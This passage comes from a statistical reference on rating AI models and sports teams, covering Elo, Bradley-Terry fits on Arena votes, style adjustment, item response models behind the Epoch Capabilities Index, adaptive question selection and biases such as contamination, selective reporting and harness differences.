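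Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *am-ELO* that each Elo update is a small step, based on a single game, towards the joint Bradley-Terry fit. Because *K* is constant, the steps do not shrink and the rating never settles.

FanGraphs compared Elo with regression to the mean for baseball teams of constant strength. Under Elo with *K* at 4, a common choice for baseball, winning a game instead of losing it always makes a team's estimated winning percentage about 0.0058 higher. Regression to the mean adds 70 average games to the record, so the effect is 1/(*n* + 70) after *n* games, which starts larger than Elo's and falls below it after about 104 games. Elo therefore adjusts too little after each game at first and too much later.

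FanGraphs also simulated 10,000 teams playing average opponents. After 162 games, the teams that Elo rated above average had an average estimate of .535, but their true strength averaged .540. After 1,000 games, the estimate averaged .553 and true strength .543. Regression to the mean gave an average estimate of .547 for the teams it rated above average, which matched their true strength. Regression to the mean is the better estimator when skill is fixed and the schedule is balanced. Elo does better when opponents differ greatly or skill changes, because it adjusts for both automatically. Fitting all the ratings jointly, with a penalty on extreme ones, combines the schedule adjustment with shrinkage, and it seems the natural choice for AI models whose weights don't change.

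### Does the order of the games matter?

For an unchanged AI model, the order of the votes has no meaning, but it still affects the Elo rating.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how the order of games affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 games between two models, then recalculated the ratings with the same results in shuffled orders. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the order hardly mattered. When the win probability was close to 50%, a single sequence could put the worse model ahead, especially with a large *K*. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles made the ratings stable.

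Stable ratings can still be wrong. A model with a true 51% chance of winning each game will lose more games than it wins in about a quarter of all sets of 1,000 games, and shuffling the results of such a set can't reveal the error.

Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models, where A played B and B played C, but A never played C. When A was much better than B, and B slightly better than C, Elo with *K* at 1 ranked C above B even after 100 shuffles. With *K* at 16 the order was right. The small *K* probably changed ratings too slowly, because B lost points directly to A, while C's rating could fall only through its games with B. The misranking was an error in Elo, and nothing in the simulation contradicted transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Boubdir and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a failure of transitivity.

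Fitting all the games jointly removes the problem, because the order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings. Arena, which used to call its ratings Elo scores, now calculates them with a joint Bradley-Terry fit.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with two others, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by recording how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method sends imaginary walkers from model to model, usually towards the winner of a match, and ranks models by how often the walkers visit them. The comparison used two datasets. The one from Arena had 244,978 votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. The other, from a controlled study called SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with about 500 per model.

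The researchers looked for sets of three models in which the first won most of its votes against the second, and the second won most of its votes against the third. They counted how often each method ranked the three in that order. They also used three quarters of the votes to predict the number of wins in the remaining quarter, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
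|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

With balanced match-ups, the four methods predicted equally well. On the uneven Arena data, Elo predicted best, but Daynauth and colleagues still advise against it because its rankings were unstable. They changed with *K* and, on the small dataset, differed between two separate averages over 10,000 shuffles. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others.

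They say Bradley-Terry predicts less well because it overestimates dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This is hard to reconcile with how the fit works. A complete fit predicts the same total wins for each model as in the data, so if it predicts too many wins against some opponents, it must predict too few against others. The problem is probably that one strength number did not describe GPT-4 Turbo's results equally well against all its opponents.

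### Team strength from betting odds

A win or a loss is a crude measure of which team was stronger. Lopez and colleagues instead used the win probabilities implied by betting odds, for nearly every regular-season game in North America's four main leagues over about ten years from 2006. When bookmakers offered −127 on the Chicago Cubs and +117 on the Arizona Diamondbacks, a bet on the Cubs would break even if they won 55.9% of the time, and a bet on the Diamondbacks would break even if they won 46.1% of the time. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin, so dividing each by the total gives win probabilities of 54.8% and 45.2%.

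Lopez and colleagues grouped the games by these probabilities and found no sign that they differed systematically from the real results. They then fitted a model of the Bradley-Terry kind:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = home team's strength − visitors' strength + home advantage

Here *p* is the home team's probability of winning. Strengths could change from week to week and season to season. The strengths in the table are in rating points, converted from log-odds.

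| League | Typical distance of a team from average | Chance of beating an equal team at home | Median chance that the better of two teams wins on neutral ground | Chance that the strongest team wins simulated play-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 32 points | 54% | 56% | 17% |
| Hockey | 43 points | 55.5% | 57% | 19% |
| American football | 97 points | 58.9% | 64% | about 37% |
| Basketball | 115 points | 62% | 67% | about 37% |

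The simulated play-offs used best-of-seven series in every league, which made the sports comparable. Each series in a 16-team baseball tournament would have to last about 75 games for the results to reflect the teams' strengths as closely as they do in basketball.

The estimated strengths predicted the rest of a season better than win-loss records did, especially early in the season. In basketball, this advantage disappeared by mid-season. In baseball, the model's forecasts for single games were worse than the bookmakers', probably because it didn't account for who was pitching.

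The baseball figure of 32 points corresponds to about 7 wins a season, compared with the 9 that Tango and Palmer found by subtraction. One possible reason is that bookmakers who aren't sure how good a team is keep its odds closer to even, so the estimated strengths are less spread out than the true ones. If so, the better team wins more often than the table suggests.

Home advantage also differs between teams. Against an equal opponent, the Denver basketball team would win 66.1% of its home games and Brooklyn 60%, a difference of about 2.5 wins a year. Denver's teams also have the largest home advantage in baseball and football, and Lopez and colleagues suspect that altitude is the reason. Adding a term for the venue to the model keeps this advantage out of the estimate of a team's skill.

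### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena (formerly LMArena) makes similar adjustments. *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind its leaderboard, includes an example that rates professional basketball teams.

Each vote is one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths that best predict the votes. Votes count only if they are cast while the models are anonymous, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

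Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, on the website of LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explained how to separate these effects in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added terms to the regression for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The length term is based on

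(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

so that 20 extra words count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. The regression estimates the effect of each feature together with the models' strengths, just as Lopez and colleagues estimated home advantage together with the teams'.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment and found that the coefficient for length was about eight times that for headings.

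Li and colleagues warn that this evidence is observational. A model that explains its reasoning may write longer answers that are also more often correct. The regression can then attribute some of the benefit of reasoning to length and underrate the model.

The parallel with home advantage is also imperfect. The league's schedule decides where a team plays, but an AI model determines the length of its own answers. Someone who reads the answers may consider a clear layout part of the model's skill, while someone who feeds them into other software may not care. The adjusted and unadjusted rankings therefore measure different things. Loading time is a closer parallel, since it depends partly on the servers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

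### Arena's current rules

Arena keeps changing the regression as it finds new biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat had an advantage, so Arena added a term for each bias. On its search leaderboard, however, Arena switched to an unadjusted Bradley-Terry fit in August 2025 while it studied how style affects votes there.

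Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear on the leaderboard. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others and weights the votes to compensate.

Arena calculates the best rank a model could hold as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. This rule is cautious. In the table described at the start of this reference, the top two models have margins of 10 and 5 points, so Arena would treat them as tied until they were more than 15 points apart. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 11 points, so a lead of 12 would be significant. The actual lead of 4 points is far too small by either standard. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 30,000 votes between these two models.

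### Ties and unreliable voters

Voters on Arena can also declare a tie, which the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A wins 36 votes out of 100, B wins 24 and 40 are ties. A then scores 56 out of 100, which puts it 42 rating points ahead of B. Leaving out the ties would give A 60% of the remaining votes and a lead of 70 rating points.

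Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compare more careful methods in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. In a model from 1967 by Rao and Kupper, the voter sees a noisy difference in quality and declares a tie if it is smaller than some threshold. If the models' strengths on an exponential scale are *a* and *b*, then

P(A wins) = *a*/(*a* + ν*b*)

P(B wins) = *b*/(*b* + ν*a*)

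and the rest are ties. The number ν rises with the threshold, and if it equals 1 there are no ties and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model returns.

When every pair of models had the same threshold, the errors in fitting the ties on Arena exceeded 10%. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary between pairs, calculating it from a few numbers for each model instead of estimating it separately for every pair. This reduced the errors by a factor of about 100. The frequency of ties evidently depends on which two models meet, not only on how close they are in strength.

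Voters differ too. Liu and colleagues give each voter a number, θ, that multiplies the difference between the two models' strengths:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ(*a* − *b*)))

where *a* and *b* are now ordinary ratings. A voter with a large θ nearly always prefers the higher-rated model. A voter with θ at 0 picks at random, and one with a negative θ tends to choose the lower-rated model. The method estimates these numbers together with the ratings, and in simulations it cut the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of that of ordinary Elo.

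The method needs many votes from the same person to estimate θ well, and Liu and colleagues left out everyone with fewer than 50. A low θ is also ambiguous, because the voter may be careless or may be a specialist who cares about something most people ignore. Removing voters with a low θ would make the ranking more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

### Battles judged by models

AI judges are cheaper than human voters. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) tested whether eight AI judges could reproduce the ratings that 55 models had received from people on Arena. Each judge scored both answers in about 25,000 head-to-head comparisons, and Kargi and Salinas fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting wins, losses and ties to produce ratings.

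The judges mostly got the order right. The rank correlation with the human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But the ratings were off by 45.9 points on average, because they were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones.

Kargi and Salinas trace this to how the fit treats narrow wins. If a judge scores one answer 9 and the other 8, the fit counts a full win, just as it would for scores of 8 and 2. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, and a judge gives A a slightly higher score in 75% of battles. The fit would put A 70 points ahead based on the human votes, but 191 points ahead based on the judge's scores.

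They replaced each win with a probability based on the difference between the two scores. They used human votes on the other models to set how quickly the probability rises with that difference, so the method needs none on the model under test. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and the order hardly changed. Lopez and colleagues benefited similarly from using betting odds, since a probability carries more information than a win alone.

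Kargi and Salinas then used the errors for models that already had human ratings to calculate intervals that would contain a new model's human rating about 90% of the time. The typical width fell from 132–261 points to 74–143 points, depending on the judge. Intervals of this width can distinguish a strong model from a mediocre one but are far too wide to rank the top few. The 90% rate is guaranteed only if the new model resembles those used to set the intervals.

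Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with AutoEvals, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals uses reward models, which are AI models that learn from users' votes to predict which answers people will prefer. If these judges behave like the eight in the study, the order of the ranking is more reliable than the gaps between scores.

### When one strength number is not enough

Every Bradley-Terry rating relies on transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply, so A should beat C 69% of the time. Transitivity fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, and it can also fail when the voters comparing AI models want different things.

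Suppose a third of voters prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B. Every voter is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, the model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. More votes would narrow the confidence intervals, but every prediction would still be off by about 17 percentage points.

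The ratings also depend on the schedule. If A and C never met, the fit would put A 120 points above B and B 120 above C, and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Weighting the votes, as Arena does, makes the rating reflect a chosen mix of opponents, but a single rating for each competitor still can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

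Ameli and colleagues propose a model with variable noise that only partly relaxes the assumption. It allows some pairs to be more predictable than their ratings suggest, but it still ranks all the AI models in a single order.

Daynauth and colleagues found no statistically significant inconsistencies, such as circles, among the AI models in either of their datasets, which supports using one number for a general ranking. But they tested all users' votes together, so a programmer and a novelist may still need different rankings. Intransitivity is a bigger problem when a benchmark compares every model with one fixed opponent, because changing that opponent can change the ranking. Kargi and Salinas therefore use many opponents.

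Comparing results from different pairs of models also assumes that the pairs faced similar prompts and voters. Arena's random pairing helps, since all pairs draw on roughly the same users at any one time, but the mix of prompts and users changes over longer periods. The battles that Arena began counting in May 2026 involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, so a model that left before then was rated on a different mix from its successors.

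Ratings are also less reliable when few matchups link one group of competitors to another. Suppose two groups of models each have thousands of votes within the group, but only 20 votes link the groups, all on the same pair of models, and they split 12 to 8. The model with 12 votes is estimated to be 70 points ahead, with a standard error of about 79. That uncertainty applies to every comparison across the two groups, however precise the ratings are within each. With no link at all, the data couldn't show which group was stronger.

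Long chains of comparisons cause a milder version of this problem. With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. If two models are connected only through a chain of nine others, with 1,000 votes at each of the ten steps, the standard error grows to about 35 points. Retiring old models can remove the shorter connections between early and recent ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that such retirements contributed to unreliable rankings on Arena.

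A tester who adds a new model should compare it with several established ones, preferably of similar strength. A vote between models rated 400 points apart provides about a third as much information as a vote between equals, because the result is easier to predict.

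## Comparing models that took different tests

Arena voters compare every model directly with at least one other, but benchmark scores often allow no direct comparison because developers report results on different sets of tests. Testers also stop using a benchmark once the best models solve nearly all of it, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Sports analysts have the same problem when comparing players from different leagues or eras, and they solve it by using players who appeared in both as a link.

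### Players who link two leagues

Suppose 40 hitters moved from one league to another, and together they batted .280 in the first and .250 in the second. Because the hitters are the same, the second league is presumably about 30 points harder, and a .290 hitter from the first should hit about .260 there. Bill James published such conversions for minor-league hitters in 1985. If two leagues never exchange players, an analyst can still compare them through a third league that exchanges players with both.

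Hitters from different eras can be compared the same way. Nobody played in both 1926 and 2026, but many hitters played in both 1926 and 1927, others in both 1927 and 1928, and so on. Each pair of consecutive years needs many hitters in common. As in a long chain of Arena matchups, chance errors build up but partly cancel, so if each year-to-year comparison is typically off by 1 point, a chain of a hundred will typically be off by 10.

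The method also assumes that the linking players did not change, and errors from that source don't cancel. Everyone who plays in two successive seasons is a year older in the second. If aging lowers the linking hitters' results by an average of 1 point a year, the analyst will attribute the decline to better pitching, and over a hundred years modern baseball will look 100 points harder than it is. Luck biases the comparison in the same direction because teams drop hitters who have just done badly. Those who play in both seasons were on average slightly lucky in the first, and regression to the mean lowers their results in the second. An analyst therefore has to adjust for age and shrink the earlier records before comparing them.

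An AI model with fixed weights doesn't age, so it should make a better link than a ballplayer.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

For test questions, the Rasch model, the counterpart of Bradley-Terry, makes this adjustment. If θ is a model's ability and *b* an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 73% chance when the item is one unit easier.

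Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 easy questions correctly, and model B answers 60 of 100 hard ones. The two sets share no questions, but a third model, C, took both and scored 73% on the easy set and 27% on the hard one. C's log-odds of success, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), were about +1 and −1, so the hard set is about 2 units harder. If we set C's ability to 0 and treat the questions within each set as equally difficult, we get the following results.

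| Model | Questions taken | Score | Difficulty | Estimated ability | Expected score on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 80% | −1 | 0.4 | 35% |
| B | Hard | 60% | +1 | 1.4 | 92% |

B has the higher ability despite its lower raw score. Its lead in ability is 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.45, so the lead is probably real. About half of the variance of the estimated lead comes from C's two scores.

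The result also depends on C having taken both tests under the same conditions. If C had seen some of the easy test's questions in training, and would otherwise have scored 50% on that test, the real difference in difficulty would be 1 unit instead of 2, and A and B would be level.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, for each item:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Discrimination here means how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Franks and colleagues use the same word for a different measure, which they apply to sports statistics. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving it if the item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. In the Rasch model, two models that answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, a correct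 answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so the estimate also depends on which questions a model got right.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated version, now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The equation is

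expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which takes the place of discrimination.

Before fitting, Epoch AI puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1. Its *Included benchmarks* explains that guessing should count as zero, so a score of 77% on a test with four options per question becomes (0.77 − 0.25)/0.75, or 69%. Faulty questions lower the maximum score. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% on its first three tiers, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers becomes 0.40/0.57, or 70%. If a model has several scores on one benchmark because it was tested with different settings, such as more or less thinking time, Epoch AI uses only the highest in the fit.

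The fit then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Scores from models that took several benchmarks show how hard those benchmarks are relative to one another. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Because the same model took both, the difference must come mostly from the tests. Once the difficulties are known, the fit can place models that took only one of the two tests on the same scale, whichever test they took. Longer chains of overlapping tests connect the models of 2023, which took tests that are now far too easy, with those of 2026.

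The scores alone don't determine the scale. As with Bradley-Terry ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. How much one point changes a model's expected score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

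Until November 2026, the index's uncertainty estimates came from refitting it to 500 resampled versions of the data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced this with a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's published score is its average over these sets, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The prior for capability is flat, so the index does not shrink a model's score towards any average, and a leader's score may still include some good luck. The fit does use partial pooling for slopes and noise levels, so each benchmark's estimates draw on the other benchmarks.

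### Does the index predict anything?

Ho and colleagues checked the index against a measure that was not in their data, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with published time horizons and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond explained 75%, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

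That is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps. The same check would be weaker today, because Epoch AI has since added the time horizons to the index.

The fit also reproduced most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71% of the variance, though these were the same scores used to produce the fit. It was less trustworthy for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimated their difficulty because few models did well on them.

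Precision falls again when models approach the maximum score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The curve is about five times flatter at 95%, so the same noise in the score produces five times the uncertainty in capability. In Epoch AI's own model, noise shrinks near the ends of the scale, so the uncertainty would only slightly more than double.

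Perfect scores, like unbeaten seasons, give no finite estimate of ability, so Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 11 points more capable than one with an expected score of 99%.

### What a lead of five points supports

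In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Within a week GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable.

On 1 September, Epoch AI gave an earlier leader, Claude Fable 5, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the November scores were about as uncertain and their errors were independent, the 90% interval for a five-point lead would run from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. Fable 5.2 would then have about a 97% chance of being ahead of GPT-6 Astra on whatever the index measures.

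The errors in Fable's and Astra's scores probably aren't independent. If the true gap between the two anchor models is 5% larger than estimated, every distance on the scale is about 5% too large. Fable's score is then more than a point too high, but Astra's is too high by nearly as much, so the gap between them changes by only a quarter of a point. An analyst can't see this shared error from two separate intervals, but can account for it with the Bayesian method by calculating the gap within each plausible set of values and counting how often Fable leads.

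A lead also means little unless both scores come from the same edition of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra's score as 166, three points below its November score. Epoch AI explains that a model's score can shift when new results for other models and benchmarks are added to the joint fit. The change of method in November may also have contributed.

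Frontier models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, but that may not hold at a score of 174. The scale is linear only in the sense that the logistic curve defines what counts as an equal step, and *General capability* argues that the size of the steps therefore depends on modelling assumptions. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but make the gap between Fable and Astra larger or smaller relative to earlier gaps.

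The index is also relative. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Once the difficulty of each question is known, a tester no longer has to give every model the same ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a technique from school and university exams, in which a computer gives harder questions to students who are doing well. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using the published answers of 102 language models. To test a new model, their program estimates its ability from the answers so far, then picks the unused question with the most information about a model of that ability.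 The information in one answer is

*I* = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

which is largest when the model has an even chance and the question discriminates sharply.

Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models at many points during training, covering 2,802 combinations of benchmark and training stage. They compared it with two simpler methods that use random questions, one measuring accuracy and the other estimating ability. To measure validity, they compared a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same ability, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. A smaller difference is better. To measure variance, they added up all the rises and falls in a model's score during training and divided by the net change. Lower is better here too, and a perfectly steady improvement would give about 1.

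| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 100 | Rank distance, 500 | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 100 | Variation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random questions | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Ability estimate, random questions | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Ability estimate, chosen questions | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

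Ten chosen questions gave almost as steady a curve as 500 random ones. Estimating ability instead of counting correct answers produced most of the gain in validity, while choosing the questions did more to reduce the variance. With 500 random questions, the ability estimate was slightly less steady than plain accuracy. This explains why Madaan and colleagues complained in 2024 that item response methods made AI evaluations noisier. The methods they criticized gave every model the same questions.

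Choosing questions also avoided many faulty ones, because a mislabelled question, whose answer key is wrong, is usually poor at separating strong models from weak ones. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the chosen sets.

Most of these models had about 7 billion parameters, and the method is harder to apply to frontier models. If none of the 102 reference models could solve a question, their results don't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or nearly impossible. A new model that is better than all of them is soon given those questions, whose difficulty estimates are the least useful. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

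Another drawback is that two models may answer different questions, so the tester can no longer compare their answers question by question to cancel out the luck of which questions were chosen. The comparison then depends more heavily on the estimated difficulties of the questions, though the drawback is probably small for two closely matched models, which will mostly get the same ones.

### Forecasters who answer different questions

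ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems and people predict real events. Forecasters can't all answer the same questions, since a question is useful only until its answer is known. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. But a forecaster who answers only easy questions will have a low average.

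The difficulty adjustment that ForecastBench introduced in 2025 treats each Brier score as a sum:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance

Suppose one forecaster averages 0.10 on a set of easy questions and another averages 0.18 on a hard set, where lower scores are better. Forecasters who answered both sets averaged 0.08 on the easy one and 0.20 on the hard one. The first forecaster was 0.02 worse than this group and the second was 0.02 better, so adjusting for difficulty reverses their ranking. This adjustment assumes that a better forecaster has the same advantage on every question, which can't be true where everyone scores close to 0.

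The accuracy of the linking forecasters may also change in this case, even if they are AI models with fixed weights. As its training data gets older, a model without access to the news has less information about current events, so its forecasts will tend to get worse. If many of the linking forecasters are such models, later questions will look harder than they are, and newer models that answered only the later questions will get too much credit. Ageing hitters cause the same error in comparisons between baseball eras.

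### One ability or several

All of these methods except the separate fits of Hofmann and colleagues put every kind of task on one scale, but scores often don't fit a single scale. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

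The difference can be large enough to change which model leads. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index. Epoch AI also calculates indexes for particular fields, and Fable 5.1 led the software engineering index by 167 to 164. The order might have been reversed if the overall index had included more software benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones. The software index is more useful to a buyer who wants a coding model, even though it is noisier because it uses fewer benchmarks.

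Hofmann and colleagues tried both a single scale for all six of their benchmarks and a statistical model that gives each AI model several abilities. Both did worse than a separate scale for each benchmark. This is a reason to check the components of a general index before relying on the total. It doesn't show that such an index is useless, because they aimed to measure performance on particular benchmarks.

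### Items that get easier

The fit gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all models and dates. If questions and answers leak into training data, the benchmark becomes easier for later models, so the fit overestimates their capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, raising a score from 50% to 60% by memorization would look like a gain of about 2 ECI points if that score were the only evidence. Results on other benchmarks reduce the error unless those benchmarks have leaked too. SWE-bench Verified is still in the index, although Epoch AI labels it flawed.

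Developers can also train specifically for well-known tests without seeing the answers. Epoch AI reports some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind proprietary ones. If a developer had prepared equally for all the tests, overlap between them would not reveal the problem.

### Scores that are missing for a reason

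Most combinations of model and benchmark have no score. These gaps are harmless if they are unrelated to how the model would have done. They are also fairly harmless if testers give hard benchmarks only to models that did well on easier ones, because the fit includes those earlier results. They are a problem if scores are missing because they were low.

Suppose a model's results on eight benchmarks, each converted to the index scale, typically scatter by 4 points around its true capability. If its developer publishes only the best four, their average will overstate that capability by about 3 points, which is more than half the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

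Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may selectively report flattering results. It reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, both of which also report unflattering results. Of the 59 benchmarks, 13 are its own evaluations, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 rely on developers' reports. Nearly all of those 14 are older tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU, so selective reporting probably affects the scores of early models more than those of current leaders.

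Requiring a minimum number of scores also helps. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling, the range where benchmarks are informative. But this requirement can't correct for results that the developer chose not to publish.

### Scores from different setups

Ho and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources generally did not use the same harness for every model. A harness that helps every model equally on one benchmark can be accounted for in the fit, because it makes that benchmark look easier. But if the harness helps only one model, the benefit is counted as part of that model's ability.

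Even with the same harness, testers have to decide what counts as the model's answer. When safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the request fails unless the tester chooses to pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators tried to measure Fable alone, while others measured what a user would get, including refusals and substitute answers. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks. Counting all of those as failures could lower the score by up to about 8 percentage points.

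Developers' own tables mix conditions too. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the row for the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, gives scores for four models and a dash for a fifth. One of the four scores has the note "High effort". Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across the available settings, so a model tested at many effort levels has more chances of a high result than one tested only once.

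## Experiments that vary the setup and the judge

A developer who tests a model in only one harness cannot later separate the model's contribution to the score from the harness's. Baseball analysts have a similar problem with ballparks, since every hitter plays half the season in his home park. They can't assign players to parks, but the schedule sends players to enough different parks that analysts can estimate each park's effect.

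### Park factors

Each team plays about half its games at home and half away, with the same players and mostly the same opponents. Suppose a team's home games average 11 runs, counting both sides, and its away games average 9. The park factor is the ratio of the two, 11/9 or about 1.22, so the park seems to raise scoring by 22%. A team of good hitters scores more at home and away, so its strength largely cancels out of the ratio. The team's hitters play only about half their games in that park, so analysts divide their runs by the average of 1.22 and 1, which is 1.11, and a season worth 100 runs counts as about 90.

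The total number of runs in a game typically differs from the average by about 4.5. With 81 games at home and 81 away, a neutral park could therefore easily have a factor of 0.92 or 1.08 in a single season by chance. Analysts usually combine several seasons and shrink the result towards 1.

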